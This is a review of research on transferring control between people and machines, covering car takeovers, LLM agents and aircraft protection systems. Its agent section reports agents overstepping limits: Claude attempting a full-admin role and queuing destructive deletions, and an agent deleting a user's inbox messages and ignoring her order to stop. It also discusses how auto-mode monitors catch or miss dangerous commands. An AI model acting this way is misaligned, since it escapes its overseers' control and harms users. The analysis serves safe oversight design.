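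The viewers in these experiments were looking at the road from the first frame, so a driver who first has to put down a tablet would need longer. But a driver can brake for a stationary car without knowing where all the other cars are.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Takeover time ends when the driver first intervenes. According to Liang and colleagues, this usually means turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. The standard figures have long come from a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and slower if they had been using a device such as a tablet.

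The mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' real cars. If these were test drivers watching for failures, they would be quick to respond, and their times would not apply to a driver who is reading. Heavy traffic also slowed takeovers in one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, where young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

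Some drivers also take much longer than average to take over, which gives takeover times a long tail. In another experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If we assume their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with a long tail, we can estimate how many would not have touched the controls within a given time budget.

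| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 29% |
| 8 s | 4% |
| 10 s | 1% |

A budget that exceeds the average by more than half a second would still be too short for more than a quarter of these drivers. The estimate for five seconds is probably too high, because the situation was not urgent and people hurry when they have to. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, reviewed 83 takeover experiments and found that takeover time generally rises with the time budget. The well-known figure of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects the budgets experimenters chose.

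Hurrying makes the takeover worse. Wiehr and colleagues describe an experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues in which drivers given five seconds to take over reacted and decided faster than drivers given seven, but took over less well. A short takeover time can therefore mean that the driver had too little time, so designers should not treat it as a measure of success.

### Budgets from two seconds to fifty

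A more direct way to find the minimum time is to shorten the time budget until drivers fail. In one simulator experiment, 27 people sat in a car driving itself at 45 miles per hour. They had no other task, so most watched the road. A voice announced, "Emergency, automation off," and the automation switched off as soon as the announcement began. The car was then 2, 5 or 8 seconds from roadworks that closed its lane.

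| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who stayed in the open lane | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Variation in steering angle (radians) | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Comfort (out of 10) | 3.2 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

A third of the drivers given two seconds failed to take over in time, even though they had been free to watch the road. Of the three who failed, one left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. Drivers given eight seconds did not steer significantly better than those given five, but they felt much more comfortable.

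Nine successes out of nine do not show that five seconds is safe, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28 percent. Another simulator experiment, on low-speed traffic jams, adjusted each driver's warning time according to whether they had managed the previous takeover. Most drivers succeeded with 4.5 to 5 seconds, but a system that many thousands of people would use every day needs a higher success rate than that.

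*Getting the driver back into the loop* (Pampel, Large and colleagues, 2019) compared giving drivers 5 seconds' notice to take over with giving them 50. The 16 drivers took over in non-emergency situations, such as when a traffic jam clears and the automation reaches its limit. In the minute after the takeover, drivers given 50 seconds controlled their speed and distance better and had a more appropriate awareness of the situation. Playing a tablet game beforehand worsened both control and awareness. Oddly, drivers who had not been playing held their lane position less well for the first ten seconds.

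Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve once the time budget exceeds the time the driver needs, but get worse if it is unnecessarily long. Drivers who see nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm. Some of the drivers who had eight seconds before the roadworks were confused about why the automation had switched off, because they could not yet see the cones.

Liang and colleagues therefore propose setting the budget separately for each takeover:

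time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

This is sensible, but the prediction has to be right for the slowest drivers, who are the hardest to predict. Their curve is also only qualitative, so it doesn't show how large the buffer should be or when a longer one starts to do harm. Giving too much time seems safer than giving too little, as long as the request includes an explanation.

### When the automation fails silently

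In a silent failure, the automation stops working or meets a situation it cannot handle, and gives no warning. Such failures directly test whether an unannounced transfer to a person can work.

In the review by McDonald and colleagues, whether the driver received a request to take over was among the factors that most affected takeover time, along with the time budget, previous experience of takeovers and whether the driver was holding something. Without a request, drivers took longer, began to act when the danger was closer, and had to steer or brake harder. The one disadvantage of a request was that drivers made more small, rapid steering corrections after it.

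A simulator experiment that varied the criticality of the situation and whether drivers received an alert gave similar results. When the automation failed without an alert, drivers took over later, accelerated or braked more sharply afterwards, and came closer to a collision.

The reason is partly geometric. Without a request, a driver may have to discover the problem from looming, the growth of the image of the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle is not too close, the angle it fills in the driver's view is roughly its width divided by its distance, so

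rate of growth ÷ angle = closing speed ÷ distance = 1 ÷ time to collision

McDonald and colleagues used this ratio to analyse 286 real crashes and near-crashes. They assumed that drivers first had a visible cue when the ratio reached either 0.1 or 0.2 per second, 10 or 5 seconds before a collision. Suppose a car is closing on a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. At the higher threshold, the driver first has a visible cue at 100 metres, 5 seconds before the collision. If the automation detects the lorry and issues a request at 240 metres, the driver has 12 seconds. The extra 7 seconds far exceed the second or two it takes to hear the request.

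This calculation is optimistic about silent failures because it assumes that the driver is watching. *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, by Louw, Kuo and colleagues, found that a visual task unrelated to driving changed where drivers looked and how they responded after a silent failure. Even drivers who are watching may ignore the cue. When adaptive cruise control failed silently, drivers reacted more slowly than in manual driving. One explanation is that they expected the image of the vehicle ahead to grow a little before their own car braked, and began to worry only when it grew more than that.

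On a test track, most drivers could use automation safely, whether or not they had to supervise it. But some who were supervising it crashed when nothing prompted them to act, perhaps because they did not understand that they needed to. Requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer earlier or prevent the crashes. This supports Petermeijer's doubt that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved, although holding the wheel involves drivers less than steering together with the automation.

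Drivers pay more attention after a silent failure. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, describes an experiment in which drivers watched the traffic and the car's controls for 35 percent of a ten-minute period. This rose to about 44 percent after a false alarm and to 54 percent after a silent error. Even then, drivers were looking elsewhere almost half the time, and the added attention cannot help with the failure that prompted it.

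The experiments do not support omitting the signal when control passes to a person. At best, drivers notice the problem soon enough to cope without a signal. Rouse's argument about busy operators does not apply here, because the machine has reached its limit and the person needs to get ready.

### An alarm, a reason or highlighted data

A spoken reason takes longer to hear than a bare alarm, but it saves the driver some of the work of finding out what is wrong. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off with 400 people online in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*. Each person watched videos from drones that flew themselves until they got into difficulty, for example in strong wind at high altitude. The take-over request lasted ten seconds. The video then stopped, and the viewer had seven seconds to choose one of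 six actions, such as descending or landing.

One group heard only beeps and had to find the problem among the icons around the picture. For a second group, the relevant icons turned yellow. A third group had the yellow icons and a voice that explained the problem.

| | Correct in all 20 scenarios | Correct in 13 selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 49% | 49% |
| Highlighted icons | 51% | 57% |
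| Highlighted icons and spoken reason | 57% | 68% |

In the 13 selected scenarios, the spoken reason with highlighting was significantly better than either of the other requests. After inspecting the results, Gundappa and colleagues had excluded two scenarios because the landing options were unclear and five because the extra information led people to the wrong decision. They did not test the full set. The published accuracy for beeps is 48.74 percent in both columns, which would be an unlikely coincidence and may be a mistake. The smaller differences in the first column are therefore a safer guide to how much a reason improves decisions.

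The drone had a damaged camera or propeller and an obstacle in its path. Many people who learned of the damage chose to land, even though another icon, which was not highlighted, showed that landing was impossible. The request drew their attention to the problem and away from the limits on what they could do about it. Several participants wanted a hint about the solution, like the "Go" or "Abort" message for takeoffs. Such a hint would help only when the machine can determine the right action.

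Gundappa and colleagues also tried shortening the message from a 3.2-second full sentence to 2.1-second fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!", but people did not choose faster or more accurately. Full sentences led to slightly better choices, though the difference was not significant. Nobody could respond until the ten-second request was over, regardless of the message's length, so the experiment could not have shown any benefit from finishing the message a second earlier, though that second might matter in a real emergency.

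The study also had no group that heard the voice without the highlighting, so we do not know how much each contributed. For an urgent request, highlighting has the advantage that people can take it in at their own pace, and it need not delay anything. Lighting up each icon only when the voice mentioned it did not help.

Wiehr and colleagues compared giving drivers a reason for a takeover request with warning them earlier. In a simulator, 23 drivers aged 21 to 29 played a game on a tablet until a beep requested a takeover, 15 seconds before roadworks. Another road user was also causing trouble, for instance by steering erratically. Each driver experienced four versions of the request, then ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

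| | Average rank | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Beep, followed by a reason | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| General notice 15 seconds before the beep | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Notice and reason 15 seconds before the beep | 1.7 | 5.4 |

Drivers ranked both versions with advance notice significantly above both versions without it. Adding an explanation, early or late, did not significantly change the ranking. One driver knew from the beep that they had to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me." Eight drivers thought even the early explanation took too long or contained too much information. Wiehr and colleagues' example explanation is 35 words long in English, which would take up most of the 15 seconds.

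These are preferences, and Wiehr and colleagues do not report how well people drove. But other experiments also suggest that an explanation can hinder drivers if it comes at the last moment. Gundappa and colleagues describe one in which drivers took hold of the wheel significantly later when an explanation accompanied the request to take over, and another in which a sound 20 seconds beforehand helped drivers brake sooner.

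The content of a request should therefore depend on the time budget. With two or three seconds left, even a short phrase would take up most of that time, so the driver can use little more than an alarm and a highlighted hazard. With ten seconds, a few words can direct the driver's attention to the right place. A full explanation should come before the request, while the automation can still drive.

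### Warning before the machine is sure

Signaling the driver early is difficult because the automation may not yet be able to predict whether the driver will need to take over. A request at every possible hazard would produce many unnecessary takeovers. Lu and colleagues addressed this by adding a monitoring request, which tells the driver to watch the road while the automation keeps control.

In a driving simulator, 41 drivers approached zebra crossings. A monitoring request came 12 seconds before the crossing. If pedestrians then crossed, a takeover request followed 5 seconds before the car would have hit them. Drivers looked at the road after the monitoring request, and they took over better than when they received only the takeover request. They also reported a lower workload and said they trusted and accepted the system more.

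If pedestrians are crossing at one in every five zebra crossings, this scheme requires a driver to look up at all five but take over at only one. A false alarm therefore takes a few seconds of the driver's attention without transferring control. But the experiment did not include a takeover request issued 12 seconds ahead, so the benefit may have come entirely from the earlier warning rather than from dividing it into two steps.

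The automation cannot warn of a problem before detecting it. Wiehr and colleagues estimate that a car in the city covers about 300 to 800 metres in 30 seconds. A map can show roadworks at that distance, and other cars might report an erratic driver, but nobody can predict 30 seconds in advance that someone will run a red light.

When the hazard is close, the car can give the driver more time by slowing down as it asks the driver to take over. At 30 metres per second, an obstacle 150 metres ahead is 5 seconds away. Braking at 2 metres per second squared gives the driver 6.3 seconds and lowers the speed at the obstacle to about 17 metres per second. At slightly more than 3 metres per second squared, the car stops before it reaches the obstacle, even if the driver never responds.

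## Language-model teammates and software agents

The machines in the older experiments could do only a few tasks, such as working through a checklist or turning an aircraft aside. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can attempt almost any task described to it. It can also ask questions and make announcements in ordinary language, which should make explicit transfer easier. But it may take several seconds to respond, which is a long time when both partners are acting at once.

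### Sharing a kitchen with a language model

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people make burgers in a simulated kitchen with an agent run by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Orders expired if nobody filled them, and beef left in the pan caught fire. Neither partner had fixed jobs, so whoever picked up an ingredient had in effect taken that task. Each could see everything the other did.

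The model was too slow to choose every movement, so simple rules controlled the agent from moment to moment and the model adjusted the agent's priorities every 25 time steps. In half of each person's games, the model also inferred the person's habits and plans and adapted to them. The groups differed in who could send messages. People clicked ready-made messages, such as a request for bread, while the agent wrote sentences of fewer than ten words.

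Eighty people took part, and the researchers kept the data from 68. Each person played three games with each version of the agent, and the table gives the average of their best scores.

| Who could send messages | Agent doesn't model the person | Agent models the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Person only | 176 | 169 |
| Agent only | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

Communication had a statistically significant effect on the score, and teams did best without messages. The first and last rows differ by about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger. Modelling the person did not significantly affect the score, although people felt that this version of the agent understood them better.

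Participants said sending messages added to their workload, but most of those who could send them averaged fewer than one, so clicking can't have taken much of their time. The two groups that received the agent's messages had the lowest averages overall, so reading may have been the greater burden. This is a guess, since each group had only 16 to 18 people. Some participants also noticed that the agent's messages did not match its actions, which gave them a reason to watch the agent instead.

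These results fit Rouse's argument about busy operators. Both partners could see who had picked up what, so the results don't support hidden transfers. People could do without messages because they had another way to know what their partner was doing, as human teams do when they coordinate implicitly.

*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) used the same kind of kitchen to study the model's slowness. Its system, DPT-Agent, acts on fast rules while a language model thinks, then lets the model change the rules. In a test with simple programs as partners, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, contributed nothing when it thought at length under a conventional framework, and the team scored −43. With DPT-Agent, the team scored 55 with the same model and setting.

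In games with 68 students, DPT-Agent beat two conventional frameworks by about 12 points in one kitchen and more than 40 in another. Modelling the person accounted for only 8 or 9 of those points, about the size of the standard errors. In the second kitchen, the students preferred the version without this modelling. Responding quickly seems to have mattered more than modelling the partner in detail.

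### Coordinating by silence

Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a card game in which timing is the only signal. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must together play them all in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. Waiting is informative because a player with a low card would probably have played it already.

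One strategy is to wait in proportion to the gap between cards:

waiting time = tempo × (my lowest card − last card played)

Suppose the last card was 20, I hold 50, and my tempo is half a second per number. I wait 15 seconds. My partner holds 40 but uses a tempo of one second, so they would wait 20 seconds, and I play too early. I can avoid this by updating my tempo after each card my partner plays:

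new tempo = 0.7 × old tempo + 0.3 × partner's tempo

After I see two cards at my partner's pace, my tempo rises from 0.5 to about 0.76. I would now wait almost 23 seconds, and my partner's 40 would go first.

A more sophisticated player treats the silence as evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

P(partner's lowest card is k, given silence so far) ∝ P(silence so far, given k) × P(k)

The player acts once they are confident enough that their own card is lower. Yang and colleagues set the partner programs to act at 85 percent confidence. These programs played with 150 people and with ten language models, three of which also played through the screen as a person would.

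The Bayesian strategy best described both people and frontier models, and frontier models could match or exceed people's success rate. However, people adapted to their partner during the game, and none of the models seemed to do so efficiently. Such a model can be a good implicit partner on average but still leave the adapting to the person, who may be busier. Yang and colleagues did not pair people with models, so they did not measure how much extra work this adapting would be.

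### Approval before every action

A software agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files or sending email. The person can keep control by approving each action beforehand, which makes each transfer explicit. Alternatively, they can give the agent standing permission to act, and interrupt it when they want control back. This arrangement starts with an explicit grant, but the agent then decides when to involve the person, so it is closer to implicit transfer.

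Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally asked users by default to approve every file change and every operating system command, so they could not start a long task and walk away. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval rate that high could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands. They caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

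The testers caught six commands that auto mode missed. Having a person approve every action in addition to using auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. The comparison also leaves out how often people and auto mode would block a harmless command. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

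People did much better in a different experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules in advance. For each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, the rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

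Yan's figures imply that people who approved every action blocked about 60 percent of the overreach. Automated review blocked about 54 percent, and standing rules only about 40 percent. The rules did badly mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went through, and people approved 133 of them at the time.

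Several differences may explain why Yan's participants blocked about 60 percent while Anthropic's testers caught 14 percent. Yan's participants considered at most 18 requests, after practising on examples. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had reason to keep checking. A tester who has approved 50 ordinary commands in a row has learned to expect the next one to be ordinary too. Approval seems to work better when requests are few, clear and reasonably likely to need rejecting.

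Everyday requests for approval are often unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For instance, a user who sees only a script's name cannot tell what its code will do.

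A person can also approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as replacing step-by-step requests with a single decision, and gives the example of Devin, a coding agent with one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. The 39 percent figure suggests that users read plans before answering. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan, since they may reject plans because they want a different design.

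A person approving a whole plan may also see a problem that no single request would reveal. It may be reasonable for an agent to read a confidential file or to send an email, but not to email that file to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

### Standing permission and interruptions

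Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how Claude Code's users divided control between themselves and the agent before auto mode existed. It defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
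| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users from the start. An agent that doesn't stop for approval also gives the user more chances to interrupt. Many interruptions are also not oversight in a strong sense. About 32 percent supplied missing context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help.

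Claude also returned control without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). Others were to clarify a vague request (13 percent) and to get approval before acting (11 percent). These stops are takeovers, and resemble the early signal of trouble that Klein and colleagues wanted from automation. But Claude did the classifying, and we can't tell from the frequency of its questions whether it asked them at the right moments.

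Claude Code's auto mode adds a check to standing permission. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

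### Handing over the screen

When an agent working in a web browser reaches a log-in or payment page, it can stop and give the person control of the browser to enter the password or card number. The person then tells it to continue. Both transfers are explicit, and waiting is usually harmless because nothing happens until the person acts. Such stops are fairly common outside the browser too. In Anthropic's data, 12 percent of Claude's stops were to ask for missing credentials or access.

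In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a browser agent that they could pause, override and restart. Across 400 tasks, the agent took 2,748 steps and the people took 1,476. People took over to correct mistakes and to express preferences they had not thought to mention. They also helped with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs.

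Some people rarely intervened, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and some kept alternating with the agent. A fourth group made brief corrections earlier and consistently gave control back. An agent therefore cannot assume that a person who takes control will return it, or that a pause in typing means the person has finished. A clear signal is also useful when the person returns control to the agent, since an agent that resumes too early may undo what the person is doing.

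Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict the steps at which a user would intervene. People intervened at about one step in seven, so a program that always predicts "no intervention" is right 85.3 percent of the time, the same as the best trained model. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percent is measured against the same models before training, which predicted far too many interventions.

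Accuracy alone is a misleading measure, because a program that never predicts an intervention can be accurate but is no use for deciding when to ask. On a score that rewards correct timing and penalises early false alarms, the best of the trained models reached 0.303 out of 1. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 0.293 without special training, and always predicting an intervention scored 0.151. Newer models may do better, but these predictions were too weak to be the only way of returning control.

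Imperfect predictions of when a user will intervene may still help an agent choose when to ask for help, much as Greenstein and Revesman's modest predictions helped a computer choose tasks. Sixteen people tried a browser agent that asked for help only when a model predicted they would intervene. Their ratings averaged 36.8 percent higher than those for the earlier agent. However, twelve of the sixteen had never used the earlier agent, and the researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random.

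### Attention, speed and undoing

A pilot close to V1 has a second or two to act, but a programmer whose agent asks to edit a file can usually answer after lunch. The programmer's attention is often what runs out, especially with several agents working at once. The share of a person's time that approvals take up is roughly

number of agents × seconds per review ÷ seconds between requests from each agent

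Suppose four agents each make a request every 30 seconds, and a careful review takes 15 seconds. Reviewing every request carefully would take twice the time the person has. Three-second glances would take 40 percent of that time, so the person can keep up only by skimming. Rouse's argument therefore applies to software agents even without an emergency.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He returns to step-by-step review when the work affects other teams. He chooses between the two based on who would bear the consequences of a mistake, which can't be inferred from his workload or the agent's confidence.

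How easily someone can undo an action matters at least as much. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the four agents in the example asked only about actions like these, the person could spend a minute on each request and use about 6 percent of their time. In the earlier break-even model, asking about these actions is worth the delay because a mistake is so harmful.

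The estimate comes from Claude's own judgement of nearly a million actions, and some that it labelled "reversible" may be hard to undo. A company may be able to restore a deleted database from a backup, but only if somebody notices the deletion and the backup is recent. The agent or a separate check also has to recognise an irreversible action before it happens.

Having the machine act at once and announce what it is doing is one of the best compromises for cockpits and cars, but it works less well for fast software agents. A driver who feels the car brake can still respond while it is slowing down. If a person takes 20 seconds to read a notice and press stop, an agent that acts once a second will have taken 20 more actions. Half of Claude Code's turns last about 45 seconds or less, so a user who looks away for a minute may come back to a finished job. Announcing work afterwards is good enough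 when it is easy to undo, but an irreversible action needs approval or a veto period before it starts.

By early 2026, the longest 0.1% of agent turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who returns after that long has to work out what the agent has done and why, much like a driver who looks up from a tablet. But a software agent can wait while the user catches up, as long as it stops before starting a task that cannot be put on hold.

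### Agents that exceed their mandate

Standing permission rests on the assumption that the agent will stay within its task. That was easy to assume of older automation, which could do little else. SAINTEX, for example, could turn an aircraft at the wrong moment but could not close an airport. A software agent often has the same access as its user, so permission to do one job can give it the means to do many others.

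Anthropic describes cases from its own work. When someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another session, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode blocked these actions, and each time Claude either found a safer way to proceed or checked with the user first.

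This objection is stronger than the usual one, that the machine may guess wrong. A machine that misjudges whether a person wants help can learn when the person overrules it, and the person loses a little time. An agent that misjudges the limits of its authority may also fail to recognise when it should stop or ask, so the questions it does ask are poor evidence that it will ask when it matters.

Explicit approval has the same weakness if the agent is responsible for requesting it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Nothing outside the agent enforced her explicit instruction. Approval and interruption protect the user only if separate software can hold back an action or stop the agent without the agent's cooperation.

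A separate check such as auto mode makes standing permission easier to justify, but it cannot fully replace an agent that stays within its limits. If the check catches 89 percent of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, it has only a 31 percent chance of catching ten out of ten. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

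## Design rules and the systems that test them

The evidence suggests five rules for designing transfers of control. Two aircraft systems in service are good tests of them, because both can take control from a pilot who has not asked for help. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulls a fighter jet out of a dive that would end in a crash. Garmin's Autoland flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it when the pilot seems unable to.

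### Act without a command when a person could not respond in time

A machine may start a protective action by itself when a person could not respond in time. A car that brakes because its driver has not reacted to the vehicle in front follows this rule, and so does Auto-GCAS. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground. In such crashes, the pilot may have passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up.

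Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and that a conscious one may misread it or make the wrong manoeuvre. Auto-GCAS therefore flies the recovery itself. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, including a short delay, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain and takes control at the last moment when the recovery would still work.

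That moment depends on time, not height. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, uses the term "available reaction time" for how long the recovery could still wait. Over flat ground, it is roughly

available reaction time = (height − height lost in the recovery) / rate of descent

A trigger set by height would respond in the same way to two jets at the same height, even if one had much less time to start its recovery. Suppose both jets are 1,000 metres up. One is descending at 200 metres per second and needs 600 metres to recover, so it must start within 2 seconds. The other is descending at 40 metres per second and needs only 100 metres, so it has 22.5 seconds.

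To find out how late the system had to act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached their comfort limit. An automatic recovery that starts after that point does not feel like interference. Lyons and colleagues call the time between that point and the last moment when a recovery would clear the ground the "nuisance budget".

Waiting this long also gives the system evidence that the pilot cannot react, because a conscious and oriented pilot would already have done so, according to Aviation Today (2018). Suppose the pilot cannot react in one of every 1,000 steep dives, and that capable pilots pull up before the trigger point 99.99 percent of the time. If the pilot has not pulled up by then, there is a 91 percent chance that the pilot cannot react. If capable pilots pull up by then only 99 percent of the time, because they often fly close to the ground on purpose,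 the chance falls to 9 percent.

This may be why the idea has been harder to transfer to light aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 situations, and a version for light aircraft prevented a crash in 98.5 percent of them. But when they ran it on data from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily in over 30 percent, especially near airports, where flying towards the ground is normal.

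The system has a good record in the F-16. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the lower one may be older.

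In one case that Shapiro describes, a student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The instructor radioed "Two recover" three times, but the student couldn't respond. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled itself upright and climbed. There is no control group for a rescue like this, but it is hard to see what else would have saved the student. The counts leave out any harm from overconfidence. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively.

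The F-16 system also has an explicit version of the same transfer, which a disoriented pilot can select. It helps only pilots who realise they are disoriented, so it cannot replace the automatic transfer.

For an AI agent, the rule would be to act without asking only if

time until harm < time for the person to respond + time for the protective action

Suppose an agent notices that a faulty script will finish deleting a company's records in two minutes, and its user usually takes five to answer. The agent may suspend the script, but it should not rewrite the script or restore the records, because those jobs can wait for the user. The designers of Auto-GCAS imposed a similar limit by ranking three requirements: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions.

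The F-16's trigger depends on position, speed and terrain, which engineers can measure and test. An agent's belief that a situation is urgent is much harder to check, and an agent that misjudges its authority could use a supposed emergency to justify almost anything. Separate software should therefore decide whether the conditions for acting unasked are met and allow only a short list of protective actions. This is the best supported of the five rules, but its support comes from one thoroughly tested manoeuvre.

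### Announce what happened and who has control

After any transfer, the machine should announce what it has done and who now has control. Autoland announces this to everyone on board and to air traffic control. According to FLYING, its first message to passengers begins, "The emergency Autoland system is controlling the aircraft."

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways to activate Autoland. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system can also detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and check whether the pilot responds. It can make the same check after an automatic emergency descent, which follows a loss of cabin pressure. In both automatic cases, Autoland takes over if nobody responds.

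Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019, and more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. It first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and the emergency systems engaged automatically. Autoland chose an airport near Denver, flew there and landed.

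On the way, Autoland broadcast the aircraft's position, its runway and the minutes until landing. The tower controller used this information to hold back other aircraft, and cleared the King Air to land on any runway. The broadcasts were especially useful because the pilots had lost contact with air traffic control, as the FAA stated in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025).

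But Autoland also broadcast "pilot incapacitation", and the company operating the aircraft says neither pilot was incapacitated. Another pilot heard someone report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. By then the automatic message had already gone out a couple of times.

The announcement correctly identified what was flying the aircraft but gave the wrong reason. If the King Air's system worked as the FAA describes, it could detect only that nobody had responded to its check. A conscious crew might also fail to respond because they were busy or happy to let the system fly. "No pilot response" would have been just as short and probably accurate. The wording matters because a controller who thinks the pilots are unconscious might stop trying to reach them.

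Most of this account comes from the operator, which has an interest in how its crew appears. AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that US accident investigators were still deciding whether the event met their criteria for an investigation. One successful landing also provides almost no evidence about how often Autoland would fail.

Without an announcement, other people may not know that the automation has taken control. In the F-16 rescue, the student's instructor was watching from another aircraft and could not tell whether the student or the automation had pulled up. He learned only after the flight, from a recording of the student's display. An instructor who wrongly thinks the student has recovered might give the next instruction while the student is barely awake.

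An AI agent should separate what it observed from what it inferred. "I had no reply for ten minutes, so I paused the update" is better than "You were away, so I paused the update", because the user may have been reading the agent's work. If the transfer affects other people, they need to be told about it too. For example, a colleague who receives an email from an agent should be able to tell whether the user approved it.

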